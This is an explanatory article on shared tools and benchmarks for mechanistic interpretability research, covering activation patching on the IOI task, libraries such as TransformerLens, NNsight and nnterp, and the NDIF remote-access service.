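# Shared benchmarks and open-source tools for interpretability research

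## What interpretability researchers study and what they can share

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Developers of modern AI systems design the training process, but training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the causal mechanisms inside the trained network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decision-making understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, guess what each part does and then check the guess.

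Interpretability research takes a fair amount of equipment. Since about 2022, companies, universities and non-profit groups have built shared software, computing services, trained components and benchmarks. Following a single experiment from start to finish helps show why these shared resources are useful.

### Inside a transformer

Most current work is on language models that use a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 768 numbers for each token. The vectors go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each layer computes a result y from the vector x and adds it back, so x becomes x + y. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they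 can ask how much any one part of the model contributed to it.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. One part of a head's computation determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another part determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in every layer, 144 in total. The MLP block works on each position separately and does more of the processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes MLP blocks as harder to interpret, because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

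After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher predicted probability of coming next. An activation is the set of numbers at one point inside the model, such as the output of one head or the residual stream after layer 5, while the model processes a particular input. Unlike the parameters, activations change from one input to the next.

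### One experiment from start to finish

The indirect object identification (IOI) task is to predict the next word in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They picked it because a simple rule solves it: of the two names, give the one that isn't the subject of the last clause.

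The usual score is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). A difference of d means the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". The subtraction cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to expect a person's name at that point. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

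That number overstates the model's performance, because "Mary" can be more probable than "John" and still less probable than "them" or "the". The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on IOI, while Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) got 92% on their own set of sentences in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The same model therefore has at least three published figures on this task, which vary with the sentences and the scoring rule.

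To find out where the model does this computation, a researcher needs a counterfactual input. Here it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is now "John". The two sentences share almost everything: the names, the grammar, the shop, the need for a name at the end. Whatever the model computes differently on the second sentence has to do with which name is repeated. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, works this through with eight sentences in four such pairs. The average logit difference is +3.55 on the original sentences and −3.55 on the counterfactual ones, with both sets scored against the original answers. (The two figures mirror each other because the counterfactual set is the same eight sentences with each pair swapped.)

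Activation patching then takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the counterfactual sentence again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value saved in the first run.

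Researchers usually put the result on a scale:

effect = (patched difference − counterfactual difference) / (original difference − counterfactual difference)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. If patching one head moves the difference from −3.55 to −2.13, the effect is 1.42 / 7.10, or 0.2, so that head alone recovers a fifth of the gap. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

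The tutorial repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads, and a few stand out. One is head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero). A researcher can also patch only part of a head. Replacing only this head's attention pattern, which records where it draws information from, has a large effect, while replacing only the content available for copying has almost none. So this head copies whatever name it attends to, and the counterfactual changes where it attends. For three heads in layers 7 and 8, the content matters and the pattern doesn't. From these results and the attention maps, the tutorial infers that these three heads carry information to the end of the sentence about which name is repeated, and that the layer 9 head then attends to the other name and copies it.

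Activation patching results can be misread. Copying original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring either one works, but breaking only one has no effect. If the job needs both, breaking either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. The first case occurs in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Zhang and Nanda, using the standard swap of names, patched heads one at a time and flagged those with unusually large effects,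 which detected only one of those three heads.

The choice of counterfactual affects the result as much as the choice of method. If the second "John" becomes "Alice" instead of "Mary", no name is repeated, and patching identifies the parts of the model that respond to whether any name is repeated at all. Two careful groups can therefore study the same task in the same model and reach different conclusions about which parts are involved.

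### Circuits, features and steering

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI with 26 attention heads in seven classes. To test it, they measured its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found gaps as large as 3.09, so the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

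Heads and neurons are convenient units to study, but a single one often does several things. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a head in the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 model that links the two halves of a year such as 1776 (which the model reads as "1" and "776"), links the pieces of long words, and helps compute the width of a line of text. To try to find better units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the original activation closely and for using few features at a time. If this works, the SAE turns a list of hundreds of unreadable numbers into a short list of features such as "a place in Zambia" and "end of a line".

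A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, usually for an MLP block, rather than reproducing the activation it receives. It can therefore replace the block, and a researcher can trace which input features led to which output features. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later layers. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which features for the man and for sport combine into a feature for talk about basketball.

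Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher takes a direction v, perhaps from an SAE, and replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If v corresponds to French text, a large enough α should make the model write more French. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when the researcher stops altering the activations.

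### Five things worth sharing

Each of these methods needs things that one group can build and others can use.

- Code that opens a model. Engineers write most machine-learning software to train or run models quickly, and it gives no easy way to save or overwrite the output of one head. Model families also differ in how they arrange and name their parts, so a group working alone would have to redo this for each one. TransformerLens, the library behind the tutorial above, loads more than 40 open models through one interface.
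- Computing time. Llama-3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes of memory before the researcher has saved a single activation. A model with 400 billion needs 800 gigabytes, spread over several expensive chips. Patching also multiplies the number of runs. The tutorial's sweep over 12 layers and 15 token positions comes to 180 patched runs on a very small model.
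- Trained components such as SAEs and transcoders. Making one means running the model over a great deal of text and training a second network on the activations, and then doing it again for every layer of interest and every new model. The dictionary that Luger and colleagues use has 10 million features.
- Websites that display components. Somebody has to find the passages on which each head or feature is most active, store them and serve them to a browser. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues built for attention heads, has a front end, a script that works through a dataset in advance, and a server for live queries.
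- Benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI sentences and about 75,000 arithmetic questions, with a fixed counterfactual for each, and they hold back a private test set so that nobody can tune a method to it. A group could do all this by itself, but a benchmark that nobody else uses can't show whether its method beats anyone else's.

### Who does the work, and on which models

The field is small enough that one paper can have authors from much of it. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability), EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), Decode Research (the organisation behind Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features) and universities including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also does interpretability research, and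 much of the research done elsewhere is on its GPT-2 model. Some people have several roles. Neel Nanda, for example, first developed TransformerLens, co-wrote both patching guides cited above, and appears in the review as a Google DeepMind researcher.

What researchers can study depends on who has access to a model's parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as GPT-2 Small, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and inspect and alter every part of it. With a closed model, outsiders can send text in and get text out, but only the company's staff can see the activations.

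Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to pick out the odd item in a set. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and a country to which only four of them belong. In 98% of these sentences, the word for the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Anthropic then released the HeadVis front end with a description of how to connect it to other models. It also put demonstrations online that cover all the heads in the open-weight Gemma 3 1B but only some of those in Haiku 3.5. The public release doesn't let users enter new sentences. Groups outside Anthropic can build that feature for Gemma, but they can't test new sentences on Haiku because they don't have the model.

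Open-weight models are a decent substitute only when they can do the task being studied. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small scored 92% on IOI but 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition. Llama-3.1 8B scored 92% on the multiple-choice questions and 95% on addition, so a group that wants to study arithmetic needs a larger model than GPT-2 Small and the hardware to run it.

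Researchers also study whether findings carry over from one model to another. Sawant and Krejčí call the hope that they do the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. Early evidence from IOI was mixed. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from the model they had analysed, and again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer. But some of those heads didn't attend to the two names at all.

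## Software libraries for reading and changing a model's internals

Activation patching requires saving a model's activations and overwriting them, which ordinary language-model software isn't built to do. Researchers therefore use access libraries, which name points inside the model, record the activations there during a run, and let the user replace an activation before the rest of the model uses it.

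These libraries build on PyTorch, the open-source framework in which most researchers write neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, with the attention and MLP blocks nested inside the layers. A programmer can attach a function, called a hook, to any module, and PyTorch runs the hook whenever the module produces an output. The hook can copy the output or return a different one for the rest of the model to use. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that early researchers in the field wrote their hooks by hand.

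TransformerLens reduces the IOI patching experiment to two calls. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on the original sentences and returns the logits and a cache, a dictionary of activations indexed by name. The second, `run_with_hooks`, runs the model on the counterfactual sentences with the user's function attached at a named point. To replace the attention pattern of head 9 in layer 9, that function takes the patterns at `blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern`, overwrites head 9's pattern with the cached one, and returns the result.

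TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also specifies the shape of the data at each point. The residual stream always has the dimensions (batch, position, d_model). Eight sentences of 15 tokens in GPT-2 Small therefore give 8 × 15 × 768 = 92,160 numbers per layer. A user can select the values for the last token of the fourth sentence without reading the model's code.

### The naming problem and two ways round it

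Most open-weight models run on Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library implements each architecture separately, and equivalent parts often have different names. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, and the attention block inside each layer is `attn` in GPT-2 and `self_attn` in Llama. A script written to patch every layer of one model will therefore crash on the other.

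Besides using different names, some models also divide the same computation differently. An attention head uses query and key vectors to determine which tokens it attends to, and value vectors for the content it copies. GPT-2 computes all three for every head in a single multiplication, which outputs 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers per token, whereas Llama uses three separate multiplications. Anyone who wants one head's query vector in GPT-2 has to know which of the 2,304 numbers to take.

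The original TransformerLens re-implemented models using one general transformer, `HookedTransformer`, and converted the parameters of each supported architecture to fit it. As a result, every model had the same parts under the same names.

Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, David Bau and colleagues published NNsight in 2024. It wraps a model's Hugging Face code without changing it. The user writes instructions that refer to the model's own modules, such as replacing a layer's output with another value, and NNsight carries them out as the model runs. It can also access variables in the middle of a module's computation, and send the same code to remote machines that hold larger models.

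NNsight works with any architecture that Hugging Face provides, and the model behaves exactly as it would without NNsight. But users must work with Hugging Face's names and adapt when they change. TransformerLens users had stable names, but had to wait for somebody to implement each new architecture and trust that the implementation matched the original. Dumas cites the NNsight developers' own tests, in which NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory.

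The mismatch can come from rounding or from coding mistakes. TransformerLens' developers expect larger rounding errors than usual in Mixtral, a model that sends each token to only a few of the MLP blocks, or experts, in a layer, because a tiny error can change which experts a token goes to. In *Special Cases*, they report that with 16-bit numbers, the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. A shift of that size changes the odds between two tokens by about 0.2%, which would barely affect the results of an IOI experiment. Coding mistakes are probably the greater worry, since nothing limits how large their effects can be.

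TransformerLens also changed the parameters on purpose, to make models easier to analyse. Before each block, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream: it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation to get x̂, multiplies by learned weights γ and adds a learned vector β. The block then multiplies the result by a matrix W. Since

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + Wβ

the library can absorb γ and β into the block's own parameters and drop them as a separate step. It also centred the parameters that write to the residual stream, which removes a mean that the next normalisation would subtract anyway. Finally, it centred the matrix that produces the logits, which shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount and so leaves probabilities and logit differences alone.

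This processing changes GPT-2's activations but not its predictions, so researchers can't assume that a direction found in the processed activations means the same thing in the original ones.

The third library of this generation is pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2024. Dumas describes it as declarative, meaning that the user specifies which components to change and how, and the library makes the changes. Like NNsight, pyvene works on existing PyTorch models.

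### TransformerLens from EasyTransformer to version 3

Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, a library for examining a model's internals, in 2022, at first under the name EasyTransformer. He had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool for the same purpose called Garcon, built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah. On the TransformerLens project page, he writes that after he left and tried independent research, he became extremely frustrated with the open-source tools. He credits Garcon's interface as the main inspiration for his library's core features.

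The project has since had several maintainers. The recommended citation names Joseph Bloom alongside Nanda. Bryce Meyer later became the maintainer, announced version 2.0 and designed most of version 3. Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. In April, Larson announced the new version in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) and described adding models as the biggest difficulty with earlier versions. Model support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models accumulated. The project had also sought funding on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, for a replacement that would let users load any PyTorch model by configuring one file.

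That replacement, TransformerBridge, loads a model's Hugging Face code and puts an adapter around it, so it largely avoids re-implementing the model. The adapter records which Hugging Face module corresponds to each standard part, such as the embedding, the attention block or the MLP, and attaches hooks to those modules under standard names. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture. `HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

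Larson announced support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, a program compiles the list of models by searching Hugging Face's catalogue for those whose declared architecture has an adapter. By default, it skips models with fewer than 500 downloads unless they come from known organisations. The list therefore shows which models should work, and the developers test them separately.

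TransformerLens' `verify_models` module tests models in four phases. It compares the bridge with the Hugging Face model, then with the old `HookedTransformer`, then repeats the second comparison with processed parameters, and finally uses GPT-2 to score text that the model generates. By default, one run covers up to ten untested models per architecture, so a run across 48 architectures tests at most 480 models, or about 5% of the 9,000 listed. The developers can run it again to test more. The low coverage is less of a problem than it seems, because many of the listed models are further-trained versions of the same few and use identical code. An adapter that works for one Llama model should therefore work for others.

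Support for very large models is weaker. The commit log of *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, GitCode's copy of the TransformerLens repository, includes an adapter for the MiniMax-M2 family, whose models have more than 100 billion parameters. The contributors tested it on a tiny model with random parameters and listed the real models as awaiting suitable hardware. Anthropic's Claude appears in the log as co-author of this adapter and about ten others. Larson hopes eventually to automate adapter writing entirely.

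Switching to the Hugging Face code changes how the library behaves in several ways:

- Parameter processing is now optional. The bridge loads the original parameters, so its activations match Hugging Face's and differ from those of `HookedTransformer`. As the developers explain in TransformerLens' migration guide, a user who needs the old numbers has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. An old script whose author changes only the loading call will still run, but some of the activations it saves will be different.
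- The user can no longer start a run partway through the model. This was useful in patching: to change something in layer 9, a researcher could begin from a saved residual stream and skip the first nine layers. In TransformerLens' *bridge module*, the developers explain that the Hugging Face code now controls the loop over layers, and that every way of breaking into it is fragile or risks corrupting the model's state.
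- One name can cover different quantities. In compatibility mode, the hook for the input to attention usually reads the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which normalise at a different point, some of these hooks read the residual stream after attention instead. Some of the old names for query, key and value inputs don't exist at all in DeepSeek's recent models, because their attention works differently.
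- The library now depends on Hugging Face's release schedule. The commit log on GitCode shows contributors adjusting the bridge for version 5 of Transformers, which had changed the shape of the data that mixture-of-experts models use to choose experts.

The bridge also still re-implements some computation. For some architectures, it reconstructs attention to expose the intermediate steps, and the reconstruction can be wrong. While adding a GLM model, contributors found that the bridge had been ignoring a setting for how attention encodes token positions, so its attention outputs differed from Hugging Face's by about 0.005. They found the error because the tests compare each component with the original. The bridge has still reduced the problem considerably, since `HookedTransformer` users faced the same kind of risk across the whole model.

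### nnterp and a silent bug

Clément Dumas, then at MATS (a research training programme in AI safety) and the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, published nnterp in November 2025. The library adds standard names for model components to NNsight. It lists replacement names for each architecture, so GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`. The original names still work, and a user who needs something unusual can go back to plain NNsight.

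Layers also differ in the form of their output, which renaming doesn't fix. Some return a tensor (an array of activations), and others return a tuple (an ordered group of values) whose first item is that tensor. In nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` returns the tensor in both cases.

Starting with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tensor instead of a tuple. Many scripts used the expression `output[0]` to get the first item in the tuple, but on a tensor it selects the first sentence in the batch. A script that used to read or overwrite the activations for eight sentences at once would now touch only one of them. Both uses are valid Python, so the experiment could finish without an error and produce a plausible but wrong number. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't count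 them or name any published result that it affected.

nnterp runs four checks whenever it loads a model. It tests that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers has only the effects it should. Dumas reports that these checks caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. They are cheap and they deal with the type of failure that a researcher is least likely to notice. He is also clear that they are sanity checks and that subtle errors can get through them.

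In the abstract, Dumas says nnterp supports 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants, but in the body of the paper he gives 21 families. An appendix lists 26 model classes that passed his tests, though some are variants of one another, such as the two for Bloom and the two for Gemma 3. Access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of the 26. That feature relies on variable names inside the Hugging Face code, so a new release can break it. nnterp also had no standard names for query, key and value vectors or for activations inside the MLP, all of which Dumas left for later. A researcher who wanted to redo the IOI analysis head by head would still have needed to write some NNsight code.

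### Murano and its two reproductions

In an interpretability study, a researcher may record activations, find the components that seem to matter, change them and measure the result, often with a different library at each stage. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt that connects these stages. Murano accesses the model through nnterp, which uses NNsight, a wrapper around the Hugging Face code. For sparse autoencoders, Murano uses SAELens, a separate library for training and loading them.

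In Murano, an experiment is a pipeline, an ordered list of steps that share one store of results. Each step declares which results it needs and which it will produce. Before running a step, Murano checks that the step's inputs exist and have the right type. It doesn't check that the output has the declared type, so a type error may not appear until a later step uses that output.

Murano also gives each component an address. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query vector of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. One step can find the heads that matter and pass their addresses directly to another step that patches those heads. So far, only one operation accepts the part of the address that specifies a query, key or value vector.

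Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the framework by reproducing parts of two published studies. The first was Wang and colleagues' work on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Bayat Makou's team replaced each attention head's output at the last token, one head at a time, with its output from an altered prompt, while holding all the other heads at their original values. The three heads that Wang and colleagues had reported as copying the correct name, or "name movers", had the three strongest negative effects on the logit difference. The two heads reported as working against the correct name had the two strongest positive effects.

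Bayat Makou and colleagues then removed all three name movers together by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference rose by 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520. Unlike in the first test, the other heads could react to the change, and some probably took over, which would explain the different result. The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out these three heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't show the heads to be necessary, which seems right. The heads contribute to the answer in a normal run, but the model can do the task without them.

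Another finding was only partly reproduced. Wang and colleagues had reported that a group of earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name by changing their queries. In Murano, patching this route lowered the logit difference for two of the three name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between original and altered prompts, and raised it by 4.9% for the third. Patching the values had no measurable effect on any of them, as in the original study.

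The second reproduction concerned truth directions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had reported in 2024 that the activations of Llama 2 models differ in a consistent direction between true and false statements. To find this direction in the 13-billion-parameter model, Bayat Makou and colleagues averaged the layer 14 activations for true statements about cities and subtracted the average for false ones. They added it to the model's activations as the model read false statements about Spanish–English translation, and subtracted it for true ones.

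They scored the effect as the fraction of the original gap between true and false statements that the change covered. A score of 1 means the model responds to a false statement as it normally does to a true one. They got 0.88 for adding the direction and 0.98 for subtracting it, compared with Marks and Tegmark's 0.85 and 0.97. The results agreed less closely for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations to tell true statements from false ones. Across 24 pairs of accuracy figures, the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points.

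These results are good evidence that Murano can express such experiments and get roughly the right answers, but weaker evidence that it saves effort. The sweep over attention heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in plain NNsight, and the truth-direction code took 10 and 14. But Bayat Makou and colleagues wrote both versions, and they warn that the counts don't measure usability. They didn't time any users or record users' mistakes. The layered design also means that a change in the Hugging Face code could cause problems in NNsight, nnterp or Murano, and a user may struggle to tell which.

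### Libraries that explain a prediction by its input

Another group of libraries is designed for input attribution, which means identifying the input words that led to a prediction. These libraries focus much less on the model's internal steps. SHAP and Captum are well known, and Inseq and Ferret specialise in language. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer library that covers both text classification and text generation.

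Interpreto offers ten attribution methods. Four of them change the input and measure what happens. The simplest of these is occlusion, which hides one word at a time:

importance of word i = score(full text) − score(text with word i hidden)

The other six use gradients, which measure how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. In an example from Poché and colleagues, a model that classifies emotions labels "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and the attribution falls mainly on "thrilled". An explanation like this usually takes 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, or a few seconds.

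This may be enough for someone checking why a classifier went wrong, but it doesn't show how the model got from the word to the label. In the IOI task, occlusion could show that the second "John" matters, but it couldn't identify the heads that detect the repetition. Poché and colleagues also warn that a score's meaning depends on the method, so similar scores from two methods may mean different things.

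Interpreto's second module makes it more like the other libraries here. It uses NNsight to collect activations, learns recurring patterns in them (with SAEs or other methods), labels the patterns and estimates how much each one matters to the output. But Poché and colleagues have ruled out adding circuit analysis, so this kind of software is unlikely to replace TransformerLens or NNsight for mechanistic researchers' experiments.

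### Which conventions have settled

The basic operations are now common property. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the documentation of eight systems, including their own, in August 2026. Seven had a direct way to record activations and five had a direct way to patch them. Only Murano and Neuronpedia had one for training probes. (This was a survey of documented features, so it doesn't show how well any of them work.)

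TransformerLens's function calls and hook names have become a convention among its users, and later developers have to support them. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work the same way in version 3 as before, and the old hook names still work through aliases. Many people enter the field through the ARENA training programme, whose tutorials use TransformerLens, so they learn its vocabulary first.

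The agreement doesn't extend across libraries. All of the following refer to the residual stream as it leaves layer 5:

| Software | Name |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GPT-2 | output of `model.transformer.h[5]` |
| Hugging Face, Llama | output of `model.model.layers[5]` |
| TransformerLens, older name | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens, version 3 name | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` |
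| Murano | layer 5, module `residual` |

Translating between these names is tedious but simple if everybody agrees on what each one refers to, which can be unclear even within one library. TransformerLens's guide to its new names lists two old names as equivalents of `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`. One is `hook_attn_out`, which in the old library meant the result that the attention block adds to the residual stream. The other is `hook_resid_mid`, which meant the residual stream after that addition. A researcher who patches `hook_resid_mid` by mistake would replace everything the model had computed up to that point instead of a single block's contribution.

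Libraries also differ in whether they process a model's parameters before recording. TransformerLens did so by default until version 3, while NNsight and nnterp work on the original model. Two groups can therefore save "the residual stream after layer 5" of GPT-2 Small on the same sentences and get different numbers. To compare their results, they need to know which library, version and settings each group used.

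## Remote access to large open models through NDIF

An access library is only useful to researchers who can run the model, and few university groups can run the largest open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need at least 11 of them just to load the model. It would also have to spread the model over several machines and adapt its experiment code to match.

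Commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude run large models for their users, but they return only text, not activations. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps open-weight models loaded on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, so they can try the code on a small model on their own machine and then send it to NDIF to run on a large one.

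### Which models researchers study

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far interpretability research lags behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a review of the field and excluded surveys, papers with no experiments on open-weight transformers, and anything from before 2019. They recorded the largest model in each of the remaining 184 papers and compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing gets 25%.

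In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40%. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware barriers explain part of the gap. That seems plausible, but convenience probably matters too. GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop and has years of earlier results to compare with, so some researchers would choose it even if larger models were free. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its data also stop in 2024, so it can't show whether NDIF has narrowed the gap.

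### One request, step by step

A remote experiment goes through these stages:

1. The researcher loads the model in NNsight on their own computer. NNsight downloads only an outline from Hugging Face, with the shape of every part but none of the parameters. If the developer restricts who can download the model, the researcher needs permission at this point.
2. The researcher writes the intervention in PyTorch code, inside a block with the setting `remote=True`. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama-3.1 8B the text "The truth is the" and set three neurons in layer 16 to 10, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".
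3. NNsight doesn't execute this code straight away. It records each operation as a node in an intervention graph, along with the points where the graph reads a value from the model and the points where it writes one back. The combined graph can't contain loops. A researcher can't use an activation from layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, for example, because layer 10 depends on layer 5.
4. NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue for a model that is already in GPU memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph. When the graph reads an activation that is in pieces on different GPUs, NDIF assembles it, applies the researcher's operations and splits it up again.
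5. NDIF runs the model with these operations inserted and returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`.

Returning only the requested values saves a lot of data transfer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its residual stream has 16,384 numbers per token at each layer, so saving the stream at every layer for 32 sentences of 15 tokens would produce about 2 gigabytes. If the researcher only wants to know how a patch affected the logit difference, the graph can include that calculation, and NDIF sends back 32 numbers, one per sentence.

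The graph also lets several people share one copy of a model. Anthropic's internal tool Garcon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, which could interfere with other people's work, so each user needs a separate copy. On NDIF, an intervention affects only its own run and does not change the stored parameters, so the next user gets the original model.

Researchers can combine many runs in a single request, which NNsight calls a session. This lets them train a small network, such as a probe, on the server without downloading the activations. They can also save the graph and share it with another group, which can repeat the experiment without setting up the same machines.

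### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a four-H100 machine reserved for one group. They timed loading each model and running activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI sentences. The OPT models in the table are an older open-weight family from Meta.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
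| OPT 125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

They write that remote execution improves the running time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Their own figures don't support this for patching alone, which was slower through NDIF at every size they report. NDIF is faster only if the loading time counts as well. With Llama-3.1 70B, it saves 43 seconds at the start and then loses about 0.4 seconds on each run, so a group with its own GPUs would be ahead after a little over 100 runs. The patching sweep in the TransformerLens tutorial takes 180. (Combining the runs in a session should reduce the loss.)

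Speed is therefore a weak reason for a well-equipped group to use NDIF. NDIF is mainly useful to groups that couldn't otherwise run a 70-billion-parameter model, and an extra 0.4 seconds hardly matters to them.

On the reserved machine, patching Llama-3.1 8B took about a third of a second in NNsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit, an earlier library by David Bau. Loading the model took 20.6 seconds in TransformerLens and 6.0 in NNsight, probably because TransformerLens was converting the parameters to its own format. These tests predate TransformerLens 3.

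Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. Petals can't apply a researcher's changes on those computers, so it sends the activations to the researcher, who alters them and sends them back. On identical hardware, the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

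Waiting times are a bigger concern. In another test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1 8B at once. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable, because NDIF handled one request at a time. Each request had a prompt of at most 24 tokens and saved only one layer, so real patching experiments would hold up the queue for longer. The developers planned to process several users' requests in the same run, but hadn't built this when they published the paper.

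### The grant and the hardware

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF through a $9 million grant to Northeastern, announced in May 2024, with Bau as principal investigator. The grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial copy of the federal award record. NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025. The grant also covers a training programme, which NDIF runs with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

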